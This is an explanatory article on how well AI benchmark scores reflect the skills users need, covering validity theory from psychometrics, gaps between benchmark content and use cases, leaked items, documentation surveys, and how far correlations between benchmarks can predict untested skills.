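# Do AI benchmarks cover the skills users need, and how can the gaps be measured?

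## What can a benchmark score tell someone about their own use?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Benchmarking took its modern form in the late 1980s at DARPA, the US defence research agency. After years of disappointing results, DARPA needed a way to tell whether the AI research it funded had made progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the agency's method, which was to set a concrete problem, give every team the same data to build with, and score the results on data the teams had not seen.

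Language model benchmarks cover mathematics problems, science questions, commonsense puzzles and code, among other things. Their readers now include practitioners, people who must choose, deploy or vouch for a model for a particular purpose. A use case is that purpose stated in ordinary words, such as "answering customers' billing questions" or "writing server code in Go". Practitioners often assume that a public benchmark is a reliable stand-in for their own use case. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) call this assumption perilous in *BenchBrowser*.

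### From one item to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides GSM8K, a 2021 benchmark of grade-school mathematics, into three parts. These are the skill its makers want to measure (multi-step mathematical reasoning), the task that stands in for that skill (short answers to word problems) and the scoring rule (exact match with the answer key). Here is an invented item in the same style: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls. How many are left?" A model gets one point for answering 27 and nothing for any other answer, even if its only mistake was in the final subtraction.

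The benchmark score is usually the average over all the items. With *n* items and a mark *s* of 0 or 1 on each,

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

A model that gets 430 of 500 items right scores 86%. That score doesn't show which 70 items the model missed, and those might be scattered at random or all of one kind.

Ordinary statistics supports some conclusions from such a number. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are sufficient for this: the model was built independently of the test items, the items are independent draws from one population of possible items, and there are enough of them. The 86% is then an estimate of how the model would do on further items of the same kind, with a margin of about three percentage points either way at the usual 95% level. More items would shrink the margin, but as Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* points out, they would not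 help justify inferring a general ability from performance on similar questions.

### Three steps from a score to a decision

Suppose the benchmark has "programming" in its title, and a practitioner concludes from the 86% score that the model will do for a team that writes in Go, a language common in server software. The practitioner has made three inferences: from the benchmark's items to programming skill, from that skill to its facets (narrower variants, such as programming in Go), and from those facets to the team's intended use.

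A benchmark score is evidence of the named skill only if solving the items requires that skill and the scoring rule registers it. Some items may not meet these conditions. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark for social stereotypes in which some items merely state a fact, such as that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim. Favouring such a sentence does not show that a model is prejudiced. A model can also have the skill and solve a problem, but lose the mark because it did not put its answer in the required format.

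Drawing conclusions about a skill's facets from a score for the whole skill requires either items spread across the facets or separate evidence that models good at one facet are good at the others. The average doesn't show how a model does on each facet. Suppose a hypothetical programming benchmark has 98 items in Python and 2 in Go. A model that solves 90 of the Python items and neither of the Go items scores 90, while a model that solves the same 90 and both Go items scores 92. For a team that works in Go, the difference between a useless model and a useful one is two points, which is within the noise. Diddee and colleagues found that a programming score can depend mostly on Python.

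There is sometimes evidence that ability carries over from one variant to another. The best-studied case is ImageNet, a benchmark that asks models to name what is in a photograph. When researchers rebuilt it from fresh photographs using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka report similar stability on several other image collections. So a practitioner who only wants the better of two image classifiers can rely on ImageNet more safely than one who must promise a level of accuracy. These results don't show whether skill in Python carries over to Go, which someone would have to check separately.

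The last step, from facets to use, depends on how closely the test conditions resemble the work. The AIMS Lab chapter gives the example of a hypothetical model that scores 95% on textbook medical questions. Questions in a clinic are messier and the information is often ambiguous, so the 95% may not carry over even though the topics match. Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that a rule for making decisions from a score must also reflect what the user gains and loses, be fair across groups of people, and have no harmful effects on the wider system. Benchmark makers can hardly vouch for this last step for every user, because users mean different things by the same term. For example, "coding ability" means Python syntax to one practitioner and concurrency in Go (handling many jobs at once) to another.

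A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the benchmark tested. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper treats this as reasonable support for the claim that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but as weak support for the claim that it reasons like a human expert. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief based on that work, summarizes the check as asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

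### Where the vocabulary comes from

Psychologists and educators faced this problem long before computer scientists did. Nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so testers infer them from test answers and call each inferred attribute a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". "Reasoning" and "programming ability" are constructs in the same sense when people ascribe them to a model.

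Cronbach and Meehl had both sat on a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what a test maker should investigate before publishing a test. The committee distinguished four types of validity, including content validity, the degree to which a test's items represent the whole of the skill it claims to measure. Cronbach and Meehl's method for establishing content validity was to define the full set of possible items and then sample systematically from it.

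Some theorists object to the term "content validity" because they think validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the content of a test. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond (2014), in *Validity evidence based on test content*, see the logic of this objection but keep the term because practitioners understand it. They agree with the critics that testers validate the use of a test for a particular purpose, not the test itself. The same benchmark of Python items can therefore have good content validity for a team of data analysts and poor content validity for a team that writes Go.

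Convergent validity is the degree to which tests of the same skill agree, for example in how they rank models. The idea goes back to *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), which distinguishes it from reliability, the agreement between two measurements made in nearly the same way. To show convergent validity, the tests must use methods that differ as much as possible.

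One of Campbell and Fiske's examples was a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its parts, covering memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The same parts correlated at .31 to .48 with the matching parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the test had completely failed to establish social intelligence as a separate trait.

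Diddee and colleagues apply the idea to benchmarks. If one test of "reasoning" uses science questions and another asks models to spot inconsistencies in stories, and the two rank the models differently, the practitioner does not know which ranking to trust. Agreement would be only partly reassuring. Two multiple-choice benchmarks may agree partly because they share a format, a problem with shared methods that Campbell and Fiske warned about long ago. Two programming benchmarks written almost entirely in Python could also agree perfectly even if neither contained any Go. Repeating a test does not help with missing content either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, notes that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically covering too little of what it is meant to measure.

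### How examiners plan a test

Makers of school and licensing tests ensure content validity mainly by defining in writing what a test should cover and having outside experts check their work. In Sireci and Faulkner-Bond's account, they start with a document that lists the content areas, the kinds of thinking each one calls for, and sometimes the parts of the subject the test will leave out. Independent experts review that document. Experts then go through the test items one at a time. They may sort each item into the content area they think it belongs to, without being told the intended one, or rate from 1 to 6 how well it measures its stated objective. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond recommend using at least ten experts and cite a rule of thumb that an item fits its objective if seven in ten say so.

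The new American bar exam, the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, is a good example because its maker, the non-profit National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), publishes the plan. NCBE first surveyed practising lawyers and legal academics about what new lawyers need to know and do, and received nearly 15,000 responses. A 21-member committee turned the findings into an outline. After taking comments from nearly 400 people, NCBE revised the outline to cover eight areas of law and seven practical skills.

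NCBE's *NextGen UBE Blueprint* (2025) sets how much each type of question counts toward the exam score. Multiple-choice questions, spread about equally over the eight subjects, count for 49%, sets of questions based on shared facts for 21%, and longer practical tasks for 30%. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Content Scope* (2025) lists the content in much more detail. It divides contract law alone into eight parts, and one rule within it, on which contracts must be in writing, has five entries. NCBE also tries out every scored question beforehand, according to its magazine, The Bar Examiner (2025).

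A reader can learn from such a plan what a pass does not cover. Family law, for instance, becomes one of the exam's core subjects only in July 2028. Until then it appears in questions that come with the relevant legal texts, so a candidate can pass without having learned any. An employer who needs a family lawyer can find that out in a few minutes. (A plan is no protection against other mishaps. The exam's first administration, in July 2026, failed in Washington State, and Hill (2026), in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*, reports on the compensation.)

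The AIMS Lab chapter says that AI benchmark makers frequently skip this stage and build from whatever data is at hand. Part of the reason may be that the method is harder to apply to general-purpose models. The bar examiners only had to study the job of a newly licensed lawyer, but people use a general-purpose model for many jobs, and a plan written for one group of users would leave out aspects that matter to another.

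### Gaps, leaks and wrong answer keys

A benchmark gap is a facet that matters to the user but that few or no items test. A model gap is a facet that the items do test and on which the model does badly. If the Go team finds a model gap, it should pick another model or plan for close human review. It should respond to a benchmark gap by finding or writing some Go items, because the model may be excellent at Go.

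With very few items, a benchmark gap is hard to tell apart from a model gap. A model that solves half of all Go problems will fail both of two independent Go items a quarter of the time, so two failures are weak evidence of a model gap. The definition of a benchmark gap therefore covers skills with few items as well as those with none.

Leaked items are a different problem. If the test questions were in a model's training data, the model may have memorised the answers, in which case its score will overstate its ability on the facets the benchmark covers. The AIMS Lab chapter describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose makers copied the items from a popular tutorial site. Its scores are perfectly stable, but the top models are the ones that trained on the site. Fresh items of the same kind would fix the leak, but if they were again nearly all in Python, the gap in Go would remain.

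Wrong or incomplete answer keys also distort scores, because a good answer can be marked wrong. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, but Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of the images have several plausible labels. The ImageNet contest reduced this problem by allowing five guesses per image, but a model can still offer five sensible labels for a photograph of a dog in a street and score zero because none matches the official one. It is therefore worth reading some of the failed items and their keys before attributing the failures to a gap in the model's skills.

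## Why is it hard to see what a benchmark tests?

To spot a gap in a benchmark, a practitioner has to know what its items test. Diddee and colleagues consider manual auditing too slow for popular collections, which hold tens of thousands of items (they offer a tool that searches the items instead). Most people therefore go by the benchmark's name, description and score, each of which can mislead.

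### Names, mixed skills, labels and averages

Benchmark names are often broader than their content. Diddee and colleagues point out that a "poetry" benchmark may contain no haiku. They also cite a real task, Hindu_Knowledge, which covers the hierarchy of deities but not the origins of the spiritual texts. It is part of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers.

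Reusing old test items for a new purpose makes benchmark names even less informative. BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions that real users asked. HELM, a large collection of language model tests, uses BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things. Liu and colleagues found no justification for this in the HELM paper. A reader who sees a bias score is unlikely to guess that ordinary yes/no questions contributed to it.

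Many items also require several skills at once. The GSM8K paper attributes the difficulty of its word problems to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the problems need arithmetic too. A model that gets one wrong may have failed at any of the three. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires. In some instruction-following benchmarks, the mix of skills changes from one item to the next, so the total score doesn't measure any single skill.

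Some of the extra demands are easy to overlook. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) rewrote correct answers to DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, in other valid forms, such as a different spelling or date format. DROP's official exact-match scorer accepted all the original answers but only a third of the rewritten ones. The test was small, so the true fall in the acceptance rate could be anywhere from 36 to 92 percentage points. Even so, doing well on DROP evidently requires the expected spelling and date format as well as reading skill.

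Items may even test something their makers never intended. Task 15 of bAbI, an older set of reasoning puzzles, is meant to test simple deduction. For example, if wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, what is Emily afraid of? *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports an analysis of how models' successes and failures on about 1,000 such items were correlated. The items fell into three groups that matched the answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one group, nearly all the "wolf" items in another, and almost all the "mouse" and "cat" items in the third. The animal in the answer should make no difference if only deduction matters, so a model's score depends partly on which animals it tends to name as frightening.

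Labels on individual items would help, but they are often missing. Diddee and colleagues give the example of WinoGrande, whose items test pronoun resolution (working out whom or what a word like "it" refers to) but have no label for that skill. In Bean and colleagues' review, 322 papers described information attached to the items, such as topic or difficulty, and 126 described none.

Where labels exist, they may not be the ones a user needs. MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, sorts its items by subject. The analysis that covered bAbI also found four main patterns in how models differ on MMLU-Pro, and these seemed to correspond to kinds of thinking, including multi-step calculation and simple recall, rather than to subjects. Items within psychology or within physics could require very different kinds of thinking. The names of the four patterns are tentative, since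 GPT-5 proposed them and the researchers revised them by hand. Still, a practitioner who selects all the psychology items shouldn't assume they test one skill.

The final score usually averages over all these differences. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation Cards* that leaderboards typically show only a model, a benchmark name and a number. MATH, for instance, has separate sections for algebra, number theory and geometry, which differ in difficulty. *Evaluation Cards* traces a reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 "on MATH" to a particular subset, MATH-500. Benchmark papers often give more detail. Of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 363 broke the scores down in some way and 91 did not. A practitioner who has seen only the leaderboard should therefore look for the original paper.

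### What 445 benchmark papers documented

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed papers that did not test the capabilities of language models, presented no benchmark results, or needed other media such as audio. Finally, 29 expert reviewers narrowed the remaining 522 papers to 445.

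The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. To check consistency, two reviewers each read a random sample of 46 papers. Their agreement was moderate, averaging .524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the shares below don't mean much.

Most papers (78.2%) defined the skill they meant to measure, although about half of the definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". The reviewers also counted 253 papers that aimed to measure only part of what their definition included, and 196 that aimed to measure all of it. A practitioner who reads the definition but not the test items may therefore think the benchmark covers more than it does.

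In the review, 55.2% of papers used at least some targeted sampling, meaning that the authors defined a range of possible tasks and deliberately picked items from it. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is easy to get. According to the results section, a further 27.0% used convenience sampling in part, but the recommendations give 27.0% as the total for full and partial use. The review did not record whether authors justified how they chose their items.

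Convenience sampling can create unintended gaps. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions taken from a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Contest writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on these questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. An accountant would care about that gap but could not detect it from the word "mathematics" in the benchmark's title.

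Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

These figures describe peer-reviewed work from major conferences. Benchmarks that companies release on their own are largely absent, and their documentation could be better or worse. The review also covers nothing after 2024. A smaller survey in *BenchMarker* (2026), which extends into 2025, found that 23% of 39 papers on multiple-choice benchmarks reported no quality control. Some of their authors had taken questions from human exams and assumed they were sound.

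### Thousands of new papers a year

Even with good documentation, nobody could keep up with what is now being published. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, searched a large preprint archive for papers that introduce or substantially update a reusable test for language models, and found 14,767 between January 2022 and August 2026. There were 160 in 2022, 861 in 2023, 2,735 in 2024 and 5,277 in 2025. The first eight months of 2026 brought 5,734, or about 24 a day. (Several papers can belong to one benchmark family, so the number of separate benchmarks is lower.)

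What the papers test has changed too. The table shows Wang's figures for the share of papers with each label in January to August of each year. A paper can have several labels. Agents are systems that take actions, such as using software tools, instead of only giving an answer.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers found | 1,683 | 3,284 | 5,734 |
| Agents | 9.0% | 13.0% | 28.3% |
| Software and coding | 16.0% | 16.9% | 19.7% |
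| Healthcare and biomedicine | 10.3% | 10.7% | 12.8% |
| Finance and business | 6.1% | 7.8% | 11.6% |
| Engineering | 3.6% | 6.4% | 8.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| General or cross-domain | 47.1% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, assigned the labels. Wang checked a random sample of 100 papers and confirmed that 99 belonged in the collection, but did not establish how accurate the labels are. Even if 5% of the agent labels were wrong in both 2024 and 2026, the share of papers on agents would still have risen by at least nine points. The increases in the professional domains' shares are less certain, as any of them could disappear if 3% of labels were wrong in each year. It is much more certain that the number of papers in these domains grew, from 174 to 736 for healthcare and from 102 to 667 for finance and business.

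This growth should help practitioners in fields that used to have hardly any benchmarks. A hospital now has hundreds of papers to choose from, but it still has to work out which ones test the tasks its staff would hand over to AI.

Agent benchmarks are also harder to inspect than lists of questions. An item may be only a starting situation, such as a website and a goal, and the skills it tests depend partly on the route the agent takes, so details of how the test was run matter more. Yet in the public results that Reuel and colleagues collected, every entry for an agent benchmark lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Scoring is also becoming less transparent. When an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers in place of a person, does the scoring, reading the answer key may not be enough to know what earns a mark. Wang found that the share of papers using an LLM judge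 rose from 25.8% to 40.3% between the same months of 2024 and 2026.

### Public items and secret ones

Publishing a benchmark's test items lets practitioners check what it covers, but the items can then end up in models' training data. Some benchmark makers therefore keep their items secret. This protects the scores, at least for a time, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing what the benchmark covers.

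*M-GATE* (2026) describes a current benchmark that takes this approach and tests grammar and translation in many languages. Its makers publish the method, the results and some sample items, including about ten to twenty grammar items per language. They withhold all live items and acknowledge that independent researchers cannot rerun the test to replicate a score.

A sample of 15 items would reveal little about coverage even if it were random. If one grammatical construction accounts for 10% of the hidden items, a random sample of 15 would miss it entirely about one time in five (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). If the construction accounts for 5%, the sample would miss it nearly half the time. M-GATE's samples also aren't random, because they come from sentences that its makers wrote but never used in the live test. They show the form and difficulty of the items, as intended, but not how often each construction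 occurs.

Keeping a test secret has other limits. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that developers can still test many versions of a model privately and publish only the favourable results, and that changes in score are harder to explain when the tasks are hidden. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five ways a test can be compromised and argues that keeping the items private addresses only one. The exact number is open to dispute, because two outside coders who applied its categories often disagreed.

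Benchmark makers can compromise between publishing their test items and keeping them private. Some publish one set of items and keep another private, but the public set shows what the benchmark covers only if both sets have the same make-up. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) lists another option, publishing the questions without the answers. This is nearly as good as full publication for checking coverage, because a team looking for Go problems needs to see only the problems. It protects less well against leaks than keeping the questions private, since a developer could have them answered and train on the result. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* adds two more options, access for verified researchers and release after a fixed delay. It also argues that openness can reduce leaks by letting developers filter known test items out of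 their training data, but this works only if developers choose to do so.

A benchmark maker could also hide every item and still publish a plan like the bar examiners', with the number of items on each facet. Outsiders would have to trust the counts, but a Go team could at least learn if the benchmark had only two Go items. The plan would be very little help to anyone hoping to train on the test.

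### What makers should document, and whether they do

Liu and colleagues proposed a fuller form of documentation in 2024, evidence-centred benchmark design, which they adapted from a framework for educational tests. Makers first state which systems the benchmark is for, who will use the results and how. They then work through five parts of the design:

- **Capability:** what skills the benchmark should measure and how the makers define them. For a programming benchmark, this is the place to state whether "programming" includes Go.
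- **Content:** what items are available and which skill each one tests.
- **Adaptation:** what instructions, examples or extra training the model receives.
- **Assembly:** how many of the available items the makers use, how they select them, and why the selection gives enough evidence about every skill.
- **Evidence:** how they score each answer and combine the scores.

For each part, the makers describe their choice, justify it, and give evidence for the justification. A worksheet turns these steps into 20 questions. The questions on assembly would be the most useful to the Go team, since a maker with only two Go items would struggle to explain why two were enough.

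Liu and colleagues completed the worksheet for BoolQ, HELM and SuperGLUE (a set of eight language tasks). The papers contained plenty of description, less justification and very little supporting evidence. HELM used at most 1,000 items from each dataset, but its paper did not describe exactly how the makers selected them. The SuperGLUE paper treated causal reasoning as part of general language understanding without explaining the connection. Makers often justified their scoring and averaging methods only by calling them standard practice. Because Liu and colleagues read the papers but not the websites or code, they may have missed some documentation. They warn that the full process could be expensive, and that people might treat it as a checklist.

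Evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show that documentation has improved much. Reuel and colleagues checked 635 benchmarks against a list of 28 items of information and found a median completeness of 10.7%, or three items. That figure probably understates how well benchmarks are documented, because the information about their design came from standardized summaries called benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 had one. A benchmark with a thorough paper but no card would still score low.

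Nayeem and Rafiei directly read the documentation for 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images, including papers, dataset pages and code repositories. All 16 gave checkable information about where their content came from. All 16 also mentioned intended users or uses, which is close to what a practitioner most needs to know, but none did so in a form that anyone could check against the data. Many of the 16 date from 2021 or earlier, so the audit is better evidence about benchmarks still in use than about how people document new ones. Neither study compares older and newer benchmarks by the same standard, so neither can measure a trend.

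The supply of tools has clearly improved. Writing benchmark cards by hand takes so much time that few people do it, according to *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (2025), which presents software to generate them. As a caution, it cites a finding that only 14% of the similar cards developers write for models mentioned risks, and 96% of those used identical text. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that benchmark cards should state the conditions of use that the makers had in mind, and suggests that conferences encourage them. As of May 2026, that was still a proposal.

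Releasing a benchmark's items with each model's answers would let practitioners check the benchmark's description for themselves. OpenEval, an archive built to show that this is feasible, holds more than 160,000 items and 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

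## When does an untested skill lead to an overestimate of competence?

A benchmark with no Go items provides no direct evidence about a model's skill in Go, but its score isn't necessarily too high for a Go team, because the model may be as good at Go as at Python, or better. The score is misleading only if the model performs differently on the untested skill, and the harm depends on how much of the team's work involves that skill.

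### How large the error can be

Let p_f be the model's success rate on facet f. Let b_f be the share of the benchmark's items that test this facet, and u_f the share of the user's work that calls for it. Each set of shares adds up to 1. Summing over all the facets gives

benchmark score = Σ b_f × p_f

user's success rate = Σ u_f × p_f

error = Σ (b_f − u_f) × p_f

A positive error is an overestimate. The formula assumes that the items on each facet are as hard as the user's tasks and that the scoring rule rewards what the user wants.

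Suppose a model scores 90% on a benchmark that tests only Python, and a team's work is 30% Python and 70% Go. Python contributes 0.3 × 90 = 27 points to the model's success rate on the team's work. Go could contribute anything from 0 to 70 points, so the true rate is between 27% and 97%.

| Success rate in Go | Team's true success rate | Error in the 90% score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 63 points too high |
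| 50% | 62% | 28 points too high |
| 90% | 90% | none |
| 100% | 97% | 7 points too low |

The error here simplifies to 0.7 × (90% − success rate in Go), which is the untested share of the work times the difference between the success rates on the tested and untested facets. The gap always creates uncertainty, but the score is an overestimate only if the model is weaker in Go. The range of possible true rates is as wide as the untested share of the work. A team with 95% Python and 5% Go could ignore the gap, because the score could be at most 4.5 points too high.

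A high score can be too high by much more than it can be too low, and the reverse is true of a low score. If the model had scored 20% in Python, the first team's true rate would lie between 6% and 76%. The score could be at most 14 points too high but as much as 56 points too low, so the team might reject a model that would have worked well for it.

Adding a few Go items to the benchmark would hardly help. If they made up 2% of the benchmark and the model solved half of them, it would score 89.2%, still 27 points above its true rate of 62% on the team's work. Separate scores for each language would let the team weight them to match its own work, provided there were enough Go items to measure the Go rate reliably.

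### Are missing facets usually the weaker ones?

There are two reasons to expect a model to be weaker where nobody has tested it. First, AI developers know the popular benchmarks and optimise for them, a feedback loop that Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, contrasts with the testing of people. Second, scarce data may cause both the gap in benchmarks and the model's weakness. A benchmark maker who collects whatever code is easiest to find will end up with a lot of Python, and so will a developer who collects training data the same way. This second reason is only an argument, but it applies to any facet that is rare in public text.

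A product's safeguards can also make it weaker in particular fields. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Many questions on these subjects automatically go to less capable models, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. A biologist who chooses Fable for its coding and finance scores may therefore get answers from a weaker model than the one that produced those scores. The page also lists a protein design score of 85.1%, but labels it as Mythos's.

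On the other hand, benchmark makers often look for unusually hard items so that the best models don't all get full marks. The research group Epoch AI started FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems, for this reason in November 2024. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, recounts that older tests such as GSM8K were no longer separating the leading models. Those models solved under 2% of the new problems. Anyone who took 2% as their success rate in everyday mathematics would have greatly underestimated them.

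The best way to find out whether leaving a given facet untested leads to an overestimate is to give the same models the same problems in two versions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) did this with answer formats. It used Raven's matrices, puzzles that ask for the missing piece of a three-by-three grid, with letters and symbols in place of the usual pictures. Models answered 200 of these puzzles both by choosing from eight options and by writing out the answer.

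| Model | Choosing from eight options | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |

Someone who needed written answers but had seen only the multiple-choice scores would have overestimated Claude Sonnet 4 by 17.5 points and Grok 4 Fast by 13.5. They would have underestimated GPT-5 by 6.5 points and ranked it last of the three instead of first. Each percentage has a margin of about seven points, so GPT-5's gain could be chance, but the other two models' losses are too large to dismiss easily. (The comparison between models is also uneven, because the researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast.)

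Models had more consistent trouble with pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues ran three psychological tests in text and image versions, and models did better with text on all three. In one test, a game of finding tokens hidden in boxes, GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 from images alone and 0.989 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. Eleven people who played the game showed no significant difference between pictures and text. A practitioner who expected models to behave like people would therefore see little reason to test the two separately, and a text-only benchmark would overestimate how well models work with images.

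These comparisons show that changing the format can move a score by more than ten points even when the underlying problem stays the same, and that the direction of the change can differ between models. None of them compares programming languages, so they do not provide the missing number for Go.

### The case that abilities rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a practitioner might reasonably expect an excellent Python model to be excellent at Go too, even if Go wasn't tested.

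In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explains this. Researchers now look for the same pattern in AI models. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then calculate one number per model, called a factor, that accounts for as much of the variation in the table as possible. With ten benchmarks, the factor would account for 100% of the variation if they all ranked and spaced the models identically, and little more than 10% if the benchmarks were unrelated and the table included a great many models.

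Haznitrama and colleagues found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. In tests of people, the leading factor typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and put models and benchmarks on a single scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model m gets one capability number, C_m, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b, which reflects how much its tasks vary in difficulty. The predicted score is

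score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and further gains in capability bring it closer to 100%. On average, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. These scores were also used to build the scale, so the percentages probably overstate the formula's accuracy somewhat.

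The scale also closely tracked estimates from another research group, METR, of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Ho and colleagues' capability number accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, and a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average would have, although few models had both results. A practitioner with no Go scores may therefore do better to consult a broad index than to rely on one benchmark whose name sounds relevant.

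More recent results also support this pattern. Anthropic's product page compares two successive versions of its leading model on 14 benchmarks, including coding, robotics, office work and reading charts, and the newer version did better on all of them. Companies choose which results to publish, but so many improvements at once would be surprising if the underlying abilities were unrelated.

### A good ranking can come with a bad estimate

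Correlation measures whether models keep their relative positions from one test to another, not whether they get the same scores. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% in Python, and 30%, 40% and 50% in Go. The correlation is perfect, and one general factor accounts for all the variation. A team that picks the best Python model has also picked the best Go model, but if 70% of its work is in Go and the rest is in Python, the model will succeed 62% of the time, not 90%. The 28-point overestimate in the earlier example can therefore occur even with a perfect general factor.

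Ho and colleagues' formula leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a Python benchmark and a Go benchmark both have a slope of 1. A model whose capability is 2.2 units above the Python benchmark's difficulty scores 90% on it. If the Go benchmark is 2.2 units harder, the same model scores 50% there, with the same capability number. To find out how much harder Go is, someone has to run at least a few models on Go items. The time-horizon result also depended on such information, because Ho and colleagues used about 60% of METR's models to work out how to convert capability into task length.

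The common factor is more useful to someone choosing between models, but one benchmark score still predicts another imprecisely. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of eight. At that correlation, one score accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the other (0.82² ≈ 0.67), leaving about a third unexplained. If models' Go scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, predictions from Python scores at that correlation would typically be off by about 9 points, and by more than 17 about one time in twenty.

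The average also includes some much weaker correlations. WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, correlated with competition mathematics at only 0.42. In another part of the analysis, a coding benchmark and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, correlated at 0.04. Krakauer accepted pairs with as few as five models in common, so any single correlation could be far from the true value.

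Choosing the top scorer adds a further bias, because some of what put the model at the top was specific to the test and does not help with the untested skill. If the two skills have a correlation of 0.82, a model two standard deviations above average on the tested skill will, on average, be only about 1.6 above average on the untested one.

### Old models make the correlations look stronger

Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from including old models, which do badly on everything, alongside new ones, which do well on everything. Krakauer calculated that release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. After removing a straight-line trend over time from the five benchmarks, the leading factor's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. The average correlation between the detrended scores was 0.71, which leaves half the variation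 in one benchmark unexplained by another.

Practitioners rarely need help choosing between a model from 2023 and one from 2026. Epoch AI publishes a capability index based on Ho and colleagues' method, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. LLaMA-7B, released in February 2023, scores 96, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. But the four strongest models released from April to July 2026 score within 1.5 points of one another, and each score has a 90% interval about six points wide.

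Correlations shrink when the models are this close together, because the general rise in scores mostly disappears while the scatter remains. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.82 over a wide range of models. If the scatter stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.58 in a group with half the original spread on the first benchmark, and to 0.28 in a group with a fifth of it. A high correlation over several years of models can therefore be of little help to a practitioner choosing between similar models.

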